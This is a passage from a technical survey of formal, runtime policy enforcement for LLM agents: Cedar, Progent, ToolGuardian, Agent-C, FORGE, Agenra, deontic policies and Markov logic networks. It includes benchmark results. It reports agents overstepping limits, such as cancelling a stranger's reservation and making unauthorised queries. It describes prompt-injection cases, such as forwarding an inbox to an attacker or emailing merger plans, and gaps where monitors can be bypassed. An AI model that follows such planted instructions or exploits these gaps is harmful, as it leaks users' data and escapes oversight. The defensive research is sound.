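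Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this with a to-do list application. One policy lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. A developer tries to merge the two into a single permit with an exception for interns. The solver produces a counterexample, an intern's request to see his own lists, which the old policies allow and the new one denies. The exception should have applied only to creating lists.

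Cedar's analysis is sound and complete, meaning that it misses no differences and raises no false alarms, and it always reaches an answer. This is possible because Cedar leaves out features such as general loops. By 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved soundness and completeness on paper, and a machine-checked proof was under way. Encoding and solving a question about their example policies took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

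AgentCore runs such checks when someone writes a policy or attaches it to a gateway. They can find a condition that every request satisfies, a forbid that cancels a permit entirely, or a permit that no request satisfies, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. In an example from AWS, an author changes a discount policy's exception from "unless the product is a limited edition" to "unless the product is a limited edition and the quantity exceeds 200". The added condition shrinks the exception, though it looks stricter, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis reports the new policy set as more permissive.

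For the office policy, the solver could prove that Cedar never allows an email whose `recipientDomain` is the courier's, as long as the attribute is always present. It could not prove that an email marked `noCustomerData` contains no customer data, because that depends on the classifier. It also could not detect a wrong number in a well-formed policy, such as a refund limit of $5,000 where the manager meant $500, because the policy would still be consistent and satisfiable.

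### A new policy for each task in Progent

A fixed company policy has to permit every call that any legitimate task might need. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead have an LLM write a narrow policy for each task, which ordinary code then enforces. A rule consists of an effect, a tool name, conditions on the arguments and a fallback. For the office agent, one could be:

```
forbid send_email when { to match ".*@courier\.example" },
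fallback return "The company is in a dispute with this firm."
```

Progent checks the forbid rules for a tool before its allow rules, and blocks the call if no rule applies. The fallback for a blocked call can end the run, ask the user or return a message to the agent. Shi and colleagues used the message in their experiments, with the reason for the block and an instruction to continue with the user's task.

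The LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has read any outside data. Progent assumes that the user is honest, whereas Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow for a user who is the attacker. As the agent learns more, the policy may have to change. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

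1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The LLM proposes to allow the tools for reading email, looking up the account and posting. These are new permissions, so someone has to approve them.
3. The lookup returns the account name `alice`. The LLM limits posts to that recipient, and Progent applies the change automatically.
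4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. If the LLM falls for it and proposes to allow the email tool, the change again needs approval.

Progent uses an SMT solver to distinguish the two kinds of change. It applies a new policy P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one therefore still needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same, even if planted text controls the LLM that writes the updates. This guarantee does not ensure that the first policy is correct or protect a user who approves Eve's address.

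Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark with banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The August 2024 version of gpt-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. These were the results under different approval settings:

| Setting | Attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted | 1.0% |
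| New permissions refused automatically | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Human review of the first policy and new permissions | 0% |

On ASB, a second benchmark with ten agent scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with all updates accepted. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues plot task success rates but do not state the numbers. They describe task success as maintained on AgentDojo and comparable to the undefended agent's on ASB. With other agent models, they report at most a marginal loss when no attack was present.

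The paper presents automatic acceptance, in which the user approves everything, as a worst case. The headline figures therefore do not measure the solver's protection, because every expansion it detected took effect anyway. The reduction to 1.0% came from the LLM writing narrow policies and mostly ignoring planted text, and from strict enforcement of those policies. Fixed policies did worse than policies with every update applied, probably because most updates remove permissions. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so asking a person each time might be practical.

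Shi and colleagues also planted text aimed at the policy writer, such as a reminder to update the policy to allow the attacker's tools. Three such attacks raised the attack success rate only slightly, even when policy updates were accepted automatically. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still lists among Progent's limitations that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax constraints. The solver prevents this only if the approver refuses the change.

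Progent also can't stop attacks that use only calls the task needs. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. The office agent's original mistake, sending phone numbers to the right supplier, also used only a call the task needed. A rule that limits the recipient to the supplier would allow the message unless it also checked the text for phone numbers.

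### Evidence about the tools in ToolGuardian

Cedar and Progent identify a tool by its name, but a tool called "convert PDF" could also upload every document it converts. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) therefore collects evidence about a tool before deciding whether an agent may use it. It reads the tool's description, records the requests the tool makes to the operating system, runs the tool against simulated services and, if the source code is available, analyses that too. Each of these sources takes more effort to obtain than the one before. The description alone is weak evidence because the tool's supplier writes it.

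Software converts the evidence into facts, including any mismatch between what the description declares and what the tool did. An answer-set program then judges them. This is a logic program whose solutions, called answer sets, are the consistent sets of conclusions that follow from its rules and facts. One of the paper's examples is:

```
deny(Tool) :-
  capability(Tool, shell_exec),
  network_access(Tool).
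```

The program denies any tool that can run shell commands and has network access. For tools that pass, a second set of rules determines whether each call during a task is allowed, using the same facts and a profile of what the task permits.

The test applied the vetting rules to eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants that kept the original descriptions. Given every kind of evidence except source code, the answer-set program rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones, an accuracy of 88%. A conventional scoring program and an LLM, gpt-oss-120b, were equally accurate when given the same facts. The answer-set program restricted or warned about the other two malicious tools, but it also restricted all eight harmless tools, so a restriction hardly helps an operator tell harmless tools from malicious ones.

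Adding source-code analysis raised the number of malicious tools the program rejected to seven, but the program now also rejected two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller whose code can run programs and capture the screen, both of which it needs to function.

All three methods also decided all 20 runtime scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, and acknowledge that the result shows only that the implementations match the specification. When they removed the explicit rules from the LLM's prompt but kept the facts, its accuracy fell to 75%, with four false denials and one false permission. These results give no reason to expect an answer-set program to decide more accurately than well-written ordinary code. The program's advantages are that it repeats its decisions exactly and that a reviewer can read the rules behind them.

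### When every call is allowed

In one of Ravindran and Deochake's cases, an agent has two harmless tools, one that retrieves records from a database and one that updates a project on GitHub, an outside code-sharing service. Each tool passes vetting, and each call fits the task. But if the agent copies the records into the project update, the two calls together send internal data outside the company. ToolGuardian blocks the second call because it has rules about combinations of calls. When Ravindran and Deochake removed such rules from the conventional program, it still decided all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight scenarios with several steps.

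Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* that guardrails on individual tools cannot address the risks of chaining them. The problem can arise even with a single tool and a perfect classifier. Suppose the office agent sends the packaging supplier two emails. The first mentions that complaint 41 came from a dentist, and the second that it came from someone in Leiden who ordered twice in March. Either description might fit many people, so `noCustomerData` is true of each email and P1 permits both, but together they identify one customer. Surapani and colleagues name runtime enforcement and limits on such aggregation as the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

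A Cedar policy for the second email can't refer to the first, because a request contains only the current principal, action, resource and context. The application could add a fact such as `context.sentComplaintDetails`, and a policy could forbid a second email about the same complaint when that fact is true. Cedar would enforce this rule reliably, but other software would have to detect that the first email described complaint 41 and store that fact until the agent tried to send the second.

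## Rules about order, history and the flow of data

A monitor can stop the second email about complaint 41 only if it has a record of the first. Policies can use this history to require one call before another, or to follow data from the call that reads it to the call that sends it. They can also count how often the agent has used a permission and track duties that earlier calls created.

### Temporal rules in Agent-C

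Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a rule language for the order of tool calls. Each rule names one or two tools, here P and Q, and sets conditions φ on the calls:

| Rule | Requirement on the run |
|---|---|
| `Forall(P, φ)` | Every call to P satisfies φ |
| `Exists(P, φ)` | At least one call to P satisfies φ |
| `Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂)` | Before any call to P that satisfies φ₁, the agent has called Q in a way that satisfies φ₂ |
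| `After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂)` | After any call to P that satisfies φ₁, the agent calls Q in a way that satisfies φ₂ |
| `Seq(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂)` | The agent calls P and later Q at least once, in a way that satisfies both conditions |

Policy authors can combine rules with "and", "or" and "not". Negating a `Seq` rule forbids the sequence, so the company could ban two emails to the same recipient about the same complaint. To enforce this, the email tool would need an argument for the complaint number, which software other than the model would fill in.

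`Before` suits approvals. In Agent-C's style, a rule that the employee must approve every outside email could look like this:

```
before(
  send_email(to=r, body=b), state(is_outside(r)) == true,
  f:ask_user(to=r2, body=b2),
  output(f) == "approved" && r2 == r && b2 == b
)
```

The `state` expression runs a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies, and `output(f)` is the result of the earlier call. The last line requires the same recipient and text in both calls, so approval of an earlier draft doesn't count.

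Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which has variables and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The variables here range over times in the trace, a list of the agent's calls with their arguments, outputs and relevant tool state. The approval rule becomes:

```
∀t [ tool(t) = send_email ∧ outside(to(t))
     ⇒ ∃s ( s < t ∧ tool(s) = ask_user ∧ output(s) = "approved"
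            ∧ to(s) = to(t) ∧ body(s) = body(t) ) ]
```

Combining such rules can require more than the author intended. Suppose the company wants a legal review, then an approval, then the email, and writes one rule requiring approval before email and another requiring review before approval. The second rule requires a legal review before every approval, even those unrelated to email. Kamath and colleagues point this out and recommend combining `Seq` rules when the aim is only that a sequence occurs.

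### Checking a call during generation

Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether the trace could satisfy the policy under some choice of later calls. If the agent tries to send an unapproved email, no later call can create an earlier approval, so the solver finds no solution and Agent-C rejects the call.

With an open-weight model, whose token probabilities Agent-C can read, the check is part of generation:

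1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards it and the model tries again.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the tool state that the rules mention and queries the solver.
3. If the solver finds a solution, Agent-C passes the call to the tool. Otherwise it discards the tokens back to the tool's name, and the model samples again, with penalties that discourage the same violation.
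4. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message in the context in place of a call.

Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities of all possible tokens, so with their models Agent-C has to prompt the model again for the whole call. The guarantee is the same, because the solver still checks every call before it runs. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the policy and Agent-C returns a call, the trace still complies after that call. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' state in the meantime. If the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, Agent-C fails closed and rejects the call.

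Backtracking mainly improves the agent's utility and reduces its token use. With the small Qwen3-8B model on retail tasks, utility was 42.11% with backtracking and 36.52% with reprompting, while conformance was 100% with both. Across retail and airline tasks, backtracking saved up to 40% of input tokens and 54% of output tokens.

### Agent-C on customer-service tasks

The experiments used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an LLM plays a customer and the agent has to follow a company's written policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each set. They report conformance (the share of runs that obeyed the policy) and utility (the share that obeyed it and completed the task).

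| Agent | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guardrail | 37.69% | 25.52% | 35.33% | 17.33% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.10% | 9.57% | 69.39% | 17.01% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.06% | 37.39% | 79.33% | 38.67% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% | 100% | 35.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guardrail | 93.04% | 76.52% | 70.00% | 42.00% |
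| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.46% | 100% | 43.54% |

DynaGuard is an LLM that judges each action against a policy written in English. It often let the agent retrieve an order before checking the customer's identity, and once let it cancel a stranger's reservation.

The developers report that Agent-C achieved 100% conformance with every model and caused no harm on the adversarial tasks, meaning that the agent never achieved the forbidden goal. Their proof already implies perfect conformance if the evaluation applies the same formal rules, so this result is little evidence that those rules capture the written policy. Utility counts only compliant runs, so blocking violations can raise it even if the agent gets no better at the tasks.

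The comparison with AgentSpec depends on how well Kamath and colleagues rewrote the policy for AgentSpec. They argue that earlier monitors can't express conditions on tool state, such as who owns an order, but AgentSpec's predicates are Python functions, so a developer could write one that queries the order database. AgentSpec also had a harm rate of zero in four of the six adversarial comparisons with Qwen models. The adversarial sets are small. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 5 of the 17 attacks on retail tasks, a harm rate of 29.41%.

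Some rules required the customer's confirmation, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records the confirmation in the trace. As with `userApproved` in the Cedar policy, the model must not be able to create this record unless the customer has agreed.

Agent-C took 480 seconds per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without a guardrail.

### Provenance and Datalog in FORGE

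The approval rule above applies to every outside email because Agent-C has no record of where the text came from. The monitor needs this record, called provenance, to limit the rule to emails that use customers' data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses an event graph to provide it. The paper's system was first called PCAS, for policy compiler, and is now called FORGE.

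FORGE inserts code at the points where an agent framework calls the model and the tools. This code records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, and adds an edge from event u to event v if v may depend on u. FORGE treats each message from the model as dependent on everything in the context that produced it, rather than trying to work out which words influenced the model. It can wrongly deny an action because of an unnecessary edge, or wrongly allow one because an edge is missing.

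The policy consists of rules in Datalog, a logic language in which a program derives new facts from known facts and rules. A rule such as `A(x) :- B(x), C(x).` means that A is true of x whenever B and C are. Rules can refer to themselves, so they can follow a chain of dependencies of any length. Evaluation still always finishes, in time that grows polynomially with the number of facts.

The office policy needs two rules to follow the data and one to block the email:

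```
FromCustomerFile(e) :- ReadResult(e, file), CustomerFile(file).
FromCustomerFile(e) :- Depends(e, d), FromCustomerFile(d).

Deny(a) :- SendsEmail(a), OutsideRecipient(a),
           FromCustomerFile(a), not ApprovedByUser(a).
```

Suppose the employee again asks for a summary of last month's complaints for the packaging supplier. FORGE records these events:

| Event | What happens | Depends directly on |
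|---|---|---|
| v1 | The employee makes the request | – |
| v2 | The model calls the file tool | v1 |
| v3 | The tool returns the complaints file | v2 |
| v4 | The model writes a summary | v1, v2, v3 |
| v5 | The model calls the email tool | v1, v2, v3, v4 |

FORGE suspends v5 and evaluates the policy:

1. Event v3 is the result of reading a customer file, so the first rule derives `FromCustomerFile(v3)`.
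2. The summary v4 depends on v3, so the second rule derives `FromCustomerFile(v4)`.
3. The email v5 depends on v4, so the second rule applies again and derives `FromCustomerFile(v5)`.
4. The recipient is outside the company and the user has not approved the message, so the third rule derives `Deny(v5)`. FORGE blocks the email and tells the agent why.

None of these steps depends on the wording, so replacing a name with "the dentist in Leiden" does not change the result. In this run, v5 also depends directly on v3, because the file is still in the model's context. The recursive rule is needed if a second agent receives only the summary and sends it.

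If the policy derives both `Allow` and `Deny` for a call, the denial takes precedence, as in Cedar. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a denied call never runs if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and gives the policy accurate facts. To intercept these actions, FORGE monitors the framework's tools and two common Python libraries for web requests, but it would miss code that opens a raw network connection to a mail server. The facts can be inaccurate if one monitored function starts several tasks at once, because FORGE may then decide before it has recorded all the events.

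### Compliance and task success with FORGE

Uchibeke cites the first version's result that compliance on customer-service tasks rose from 48% to 93% across frontier models, with no violations in the monitored runs. According to the blog article *Compiled Policy Enforcement* (2026), 48% is the rate with policies in the prompt. If no monitored run broke the policy, 93% cannot simply be the share of runs without a violation, and it may also depend on whether the agent finished the task. The current version's main results no longer include these figures and report task success separately.

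Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. All agents had the written policy in their prompts, and half of the runs also had FORGE. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

Blocking an agent's action can help it finish a task if the action was a mistake and the message explains why. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. Success on those 33 was 31.1 percentage points higher than without FORGE. Averaged over all 150, that gain is 6.8 points (31.1 × 33/150), which accounts for the entire improvement. GPT-5.2's success rate on airline tasks rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, and Gemini's estimated chance of succeeding in four attempts out of four fell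 from 76% to 68%.

In a smaller experiment, closer to the office case, a GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document containing a planted instruction to email top-secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Under three FORGE configurations, it never sent them, and it still sent a harmless report in every trial. But that report came from inside the company and went to a colleague, so the experiment did not test whether FORGE would block legitimate mail to outsiders.

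FORGE can also track approvals between agents. Palumbo and colleagues applied it to MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. A supervisor had to approve each new session of an agent that queries drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and all 15 answers were correct in both conditions. Average running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE, mainly because agents had to obtain approval and retry after a block. The policy check itself took a median of less than one millisecond on τ²-Bench.

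### How provenance spreads

The rule that blocks the summary also blocks harmless messages, such as lunch reservations. Once the complaints file enters the model's context, every later message from the model depends on it and gets the label `FromCustomerFile`. For a single agent that keeps its full history, the policy therefore applies to the same emails as an AgentSpec predicate that checks for an earlier read of a customer file.

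A new request doesn't clear the label either. FORGE records a user's message as dependent on the latest message the user has seen, so the employee's next request inherits the label from the agent's last reply. Datalog rules add facts and never remove them, so the number of labelled events can only grow. If each step had an independent 5% chance of opening a customer file, about 64% of conversations (1 − 0.95²⁰) would carry the label after twenty steps.

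Palumbo and colleagues examine OpenClaw, a personal agent that serves several people and adds facts from a shared memory to the model's context at every turn. Tracking data through this memory would close the gap left by an AgentSpec rule that examines only the current trajectory. But the label on one private fact in the memory could then spread to every later message, whoever receives it. Their OpenClaw policy therefore also uses rules about message content, along with checks on identity and approval.

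AgentDojo gives a measure of how many legitimate tasks such rules can block. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o and wrote two policies for FORGE. The first, from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids consequential calls whenever the context contains untrusted content, and also restricts where confidential data can go. The second examines each call and its arguments. It can allow a call after the agent has read untrusted text if the user asked for that action and the target comes from an acceptable source. In these results, every agent also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results:

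| Added defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| LLM selects permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with rules on arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Without any attack, the FIDES policy reduced the number of completed tasks by about 60%. Many useful tasks require an agent to read outside content and then act on it, like the to-do list from Alice in Progent's example, so a ban on acting after reading blocks these tasks along with the attacks. Checking individual arguments recovered about half of the lost tasks while keeping attack success below 1%. The simpler tool filter preserved more tasks than either FORGE policy but let through at least three times as many attacks. Companies could reasonably choose different policies,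 depending on how much harm one successful attack would do.

Operators can also limit the spread by separating agents. An agent that reserves tables and never receives customer data can email a restaurant freely, because nothing in its messages can come from the complaints file. Two other systems, SEAgent and Maris, control flows between agents. SEAgent applies mandatory access control, in which an administrator's labels bind every agent and tool, and tracks the flow of information between them in a graph. It is designed particularly for cases where an agent gets a more privileged agent to act for it. Maris places reference monitors inside the messaging system of a multi-agent application, so it can stop private data before it reaches another agent and affects that agent's later messages.

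### Declassification in Agenra

If the supplier needs information derived from the complaints file, some component must be able to remove the label. This is called declassification. In the policy language described by Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, every value carries a label ℓ = (s, C, t), where s is its sensitivity, C its categories and t whether its source is trusted. When an operation combines two values, the result has this label:

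(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

The result is as sensitive as its most sensitive input, belongs to every category its inputs belong to, and is trusted only if every input is. Labels spread here too, but an application can declare that a particular operation lowers them. For the office agent, an operation called `Sanitize` might copy the number of complaints and the types of damage from the file and mark the result Public. The file itself remains Confidential, so combining it with the public summary produces a Confidential result that cannot leave the company.

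Agenra can distinguish the summary from everything else the agent has read because the agent refers to stored values by handles instead of retyping them. A call such as `Send(body=s, recipient=a)` shows the monitor exactly which values it will use. But the body must therefore come from a registered operation or a fixed text, so the model can't add a sentence of its own without another operation that tracks its inputs.

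Changing a label does not remove personal data, so the application has to ensure that `Sanitize` omits the names. The policy also has to control what enters `Sanitize`. In one example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an attacker's text passes through `Sanitize`, receives the Public label and uses up the only permission to release a report. An additional rule prevents this by allowing `Sanitize` to process only the result of reading the intended report.

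The agent can use a reviewer's approval only once, for a call with exactly the values the reviewer saw. If the agent edits the summary, or even generates the same text again, it needs a new approval. Approval doesn't change a label, so a reviewer cannot authorise sending the raw file if the policy allows only Public data in outside mail. A company that wants to let the employee make that exception has to write it into the policy.

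### Permissions that run out

Agenra's permissions also have quotas. A limit of one email to the supplier would have stopped the second message about complaint 41 regardless of its content, but it would also stop a correction to the first. A failed attempt counts towards the quota because a mail server may time out after sending the message.

When permissions have quotas, widening one can make a previously successful sequence of calls fail. Suppose the agent has two permissions, in this order: one email to the supplier and one email to an auditor. It emails the auditor and then the supplier, and both calls succeed. The company then widens the first permission to cover either recipient. Agenra always uses the first matching permission with quota left, so the email to the auditor now uses up the first permission. The email to the supplier then fails because the second permission doesn't cover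 it. However, the agent can now send two emails to the auditor, which the old policy prevented.

A better way of choosing permissions would not fully solve the problem, because the monitor has to choose before the next call is known. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C. A call to A must use up one of them. If the monitor uses up the first, a later call to B will fail, and if it uses up the second, a later call to C will fail.

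Shivakumar and colleagues check each revision of a policy before the application uses it, to ensure that every sequence of calls the old policy admitted is still possible under the new one. They look for a simulation, which is a relation between the old and new quota counters. Whenever the old policy can count a call against a permission's quota, the new one must also have a permission it can count the call against, and the updated counters must still be in the relation. If this holds at the start and after every possible step, the new policy admits every sequence the old one did, whatever its length.

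They tested the check on 51 revisions that they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the email quota from one to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second email, which may be what the company wanted to prevent.

The component that decides on calls is compiled from Lean, the language used for Cedar's proofs. Shivakumar and colleagues prove several properties of this core:

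- The agent never exceeds a permission's quota, and every call needs permission from both the user's list and the application's own list.
- If a rule requires an argument to come from a particular operation, every admitted call satisfies it.
- A certified revision preserves the old sequences, provided that calls run one at a time and the tools return the same results under both policies.

A further theorem is that if every outside email requires a Public label, no admitted email has a Confidential source unless the data passed through an operation that may declassify it. This assumes that the labels on sources are right and that tools report all their inputs. Even then, a model that has read the complaints could leak something about them through its choice between two public texts, although neither text contains data from the file.

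Python code that the proofs don't cover translates the policy, passes calls to the Lean core and runs the tools. An error in this code could make the agent run a different call from the one the core approved. The protection against tampering also relies on Python object identity, which Shivakumar and colleagues say does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code would need a separate process or sandbox.

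### Duties

A deontic policy can state what an agent must do as well as what it may and must not do. The name comes from deontic logic, the study of permission, prohibition and obligation. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies such policies to agents that can install software and work with agents in other organisations. There, one permitted action can create a duty to perform another. For instance, an agent that discloses data can be required to report the disclosure.

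Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions because an agent can break a duty by doing nothing. In Agent-C, an `After` rule can require the agent to write an entry in the disclosure register after each outside email. The solver accepts the email because the agent could still write the entry later. If the agent then tries to finish without writing it, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but the email has already been sent. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without such an error.

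A policy's author can often turn a duty into a condition on a later call. Palumbo and colleagues do this for a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. FORGE lets the agent put off security scans indefinitely, but prevents it from uploading its changes until the scans have covered every recent edit. Likewise, a policy could require the office agent to register each outside email before sending the next one. This rule is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor can enforce it, although the last email of the day might remain unregistered.

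The method doesn't work for a duty with a deadline and no later call to block. If the company must delete a customer's complaint within 30 days of her request, the deadline can pass while the agent is idle, and a monitor that responds only to tool calls will not react. Datalog also has no built-in notion of time, so Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding temporal operators to express deadlines without tracking timestamps separately. Even with those operators, the company would need a scheduler to check the deadline and delete the complaint or alert an employee.

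## Markov logic networks and weighted rules

All the rule languages described so far need each predicate to be either true or false when the monitor decides. A classifier that looks for personal data usually returns a score instead, perhaps 0.7 for the summary that mentions "the dentist in Leiden". Somebody then has to choose a cut-off, and the monitor treats even a score just above it as certain. Probabilistic logic calculates with the score itself, and a Markov logic network (MLN) also allows the rules to be uncertain.

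### Weighted rules and possible worlds

In *Markov Logic Networks* (2006), Richardson and Domingos define an MLN as a set of pairs (Fᵢ, wᵢ). Each Fᵢ is a formula in first-order logic, and wᵢ is a real number called its weight. The office policy could become this weighted rule:

```
2.0   Outside(m) ∧ Personal(m) ∧ ¬Approved(m) ⇒ Unsafe(m)
```

The variable m stands for any message. A message violates the rule only if it goes outside the company, contains personal data and lacks approval, but is not unsafe.

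To calculate with the rule, software first grounds it by replacing m with each particular message. For a single message there are four statements to settle (outside, personal, approved, unsafe), called ground atoms. Each can be true or false, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds. The MLN gives each world x the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here nᵢ(x) is the number of true groundings of rule i in world x, and the sum runs over all the rules. The exponential turns that sum into a positive number. Dividing by Z, the total of these numbers over all possible worlds, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

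In the office example, 15 of the 16 worlds satisfy the rule, and each has the value e² (about 7.39). The world that violates it has the value e⁰ = 1. Z is therefore 15e² + 1 (about 111.8), so each satisfying world has a probability of about 6.6% and the violating world about 0.9%. With two messages, a world in which both violate the rule is e⁴ (about 55) times less probable than one in which neither does.

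Suppose the monitor knows that the message goes outside, contains personal data and has no approval. Only two worlds fit these facts, one in which the message is unsafe (value e²) and one in which it is safe (value 1). The probability that it is unsafe is therefore e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The MLN gives only this probability, and the company still has to choose the threshold above which the monitor blocks a call.

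The definition of a Markov logic network requires a finite set of objects and, in its basic form, assumes no others exist. A monitor would have to add each new recipient or tool to the set before calculating anything about it.

### Hard rules and the meaning of a weight

Richardson and Domingos work through the simplest case, a single rule R ⇒ S with weight w. If R is true, the probability of S is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ):

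| Weight | Probability of S when R is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

As the weight grows, the probability approaches 1, the same result as in ordinary logic. Richardson and Domingos prove this for any set of rules that can all hold in the same world. As the weight shared by all the rules tends to infinity, the probability of worlds that violate any rule tends to zero, and the remaining worlds become equally probable. A hard rule is therefore the limit of a weighted rule, and software can implement it by giving worlds that violate it a probability of zero.

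Hard rules are guaranteed to hold only if some world satisfies all of them. *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (Lee and Wang, 2016) describes a related language whose rules can have infinite weight. In one example, one data source records that a bird called Jo is resident, another records that Jo is migratory, and a rule states that no bird is both. All three statements have infinite weight, but no world satisfies them all. This leaves three worlds, each with probability 1/3 and each violating one of the statements. A company that relies on hard rules should therefore check that they are consistent before using them, for instance with an SMT solver like the one that analyses Cedar policies.

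A finite weight is easy to mistake for a probability. The weight of 2 in the office rule gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.88 once the three conditions hold, but the rule itself, taken as a statement about an unknown message, is true with probability 0.99. The effect of the weight also depends on the rest of the network:

- If someone adds the rule ¬Unsafe(m) with weight 3, because most messages are harmless, the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.88 to 0.27.
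- If two departments submit the same rule and nobody removes the duplicate, it rises to 0.98.
- If the rule also has a variable for the recipient and the email goes to three outside addresses, it has three relevant groundings, and the probability rises to 0.998.

A reviewer therefore can't judge a weighted rule without considering the other rules, whereas a Cedar forbid policy blocks every request that matches it, whatever other policies exist. Richardson and Domingos recommend stating how probable each formula should be and letting an algorithm find weights that produce those probabilities.

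### When the detector gives 0.7

Suppose the monitor knows that the recipient is outside and that there is no approval, but the personal-data detector returns 0.7. Nothing else bears on whether the message is unsafe, so "unsafe" starts even, at 0.5. One way to use the score is to multiply it into the value of each world:

| Personal data | Unsafe | Detector's factor | Rule's factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
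| Yes | Yes | 0.7 | e² | 5.17 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | e² | 2.22 |
| No | No | 0.3 | e² | 2.22 |

The even start would multiply every row by 0.5, which cancels when we divide by the total. The two unsafe rows add up to 7.39 out of 10.31, so the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.72.

Another way is to calculate the probability separately for each case and average the results, weighted by how likely each case is. If the message contains personal data, the probability is 0.88. If it doesn't, the rule doesn't apply and the probability stays at 0.5. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.77.

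The difference arises because multiplication lowers the probability of personal data from 0.70 to about 0.57 (the first two rows of the table add up to 5.87 out of 10.31). The probability falls because the rule penalises one of the two worlds with personal data and neither of the worlds without it. Averaging with 0.57 instead of 0.70 gives 0.72 again.

This backward inference makes sense if there is separate evidence about the conclusion. If a good general classifier rates a text as harmless, that is a reason to doubt another classifier that labels it as describing self-harm. In the office policy, however, "unsafe" is only inferred from the other facts, and its starting value of 0.5 is a placeholder. Whether the policy forbids a message does not affect whether the message contains a phone number. Averaging is the better method here, provided that about 70% of the messages scored at 0.7 contain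 personal data.

With a threshold of 0.75, the monitor would send this email under multiplication and block it under averaging. For the monitor to block it, the detector's score would have to reach 0.77 under multiplication but only 0.66 under averaging. Even an infinite weight wouldn't remove the gap, since multiplication would give 0.77 and averaging 0.85.

Unrelated rules can distort the probabilities further. Suppose the company adds Personal(m) ⇒ NeedsReview(m), also with weight 2, and "needs review" is unknown and starts at 0.5. Under multiplication, this second rule lowers the probability of personal data to 0.43 and that of "unsafe" to 0.66, although it has nothing to do with safety. An operator could bring the probability of personal data back to 0.70 by entering 0.88 in place of the detector's 0.70, but the number to enter would change whenever someone changed the rules. With the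 first rule alone, it would be 0.80.

### ProbLog and fuzzy logic

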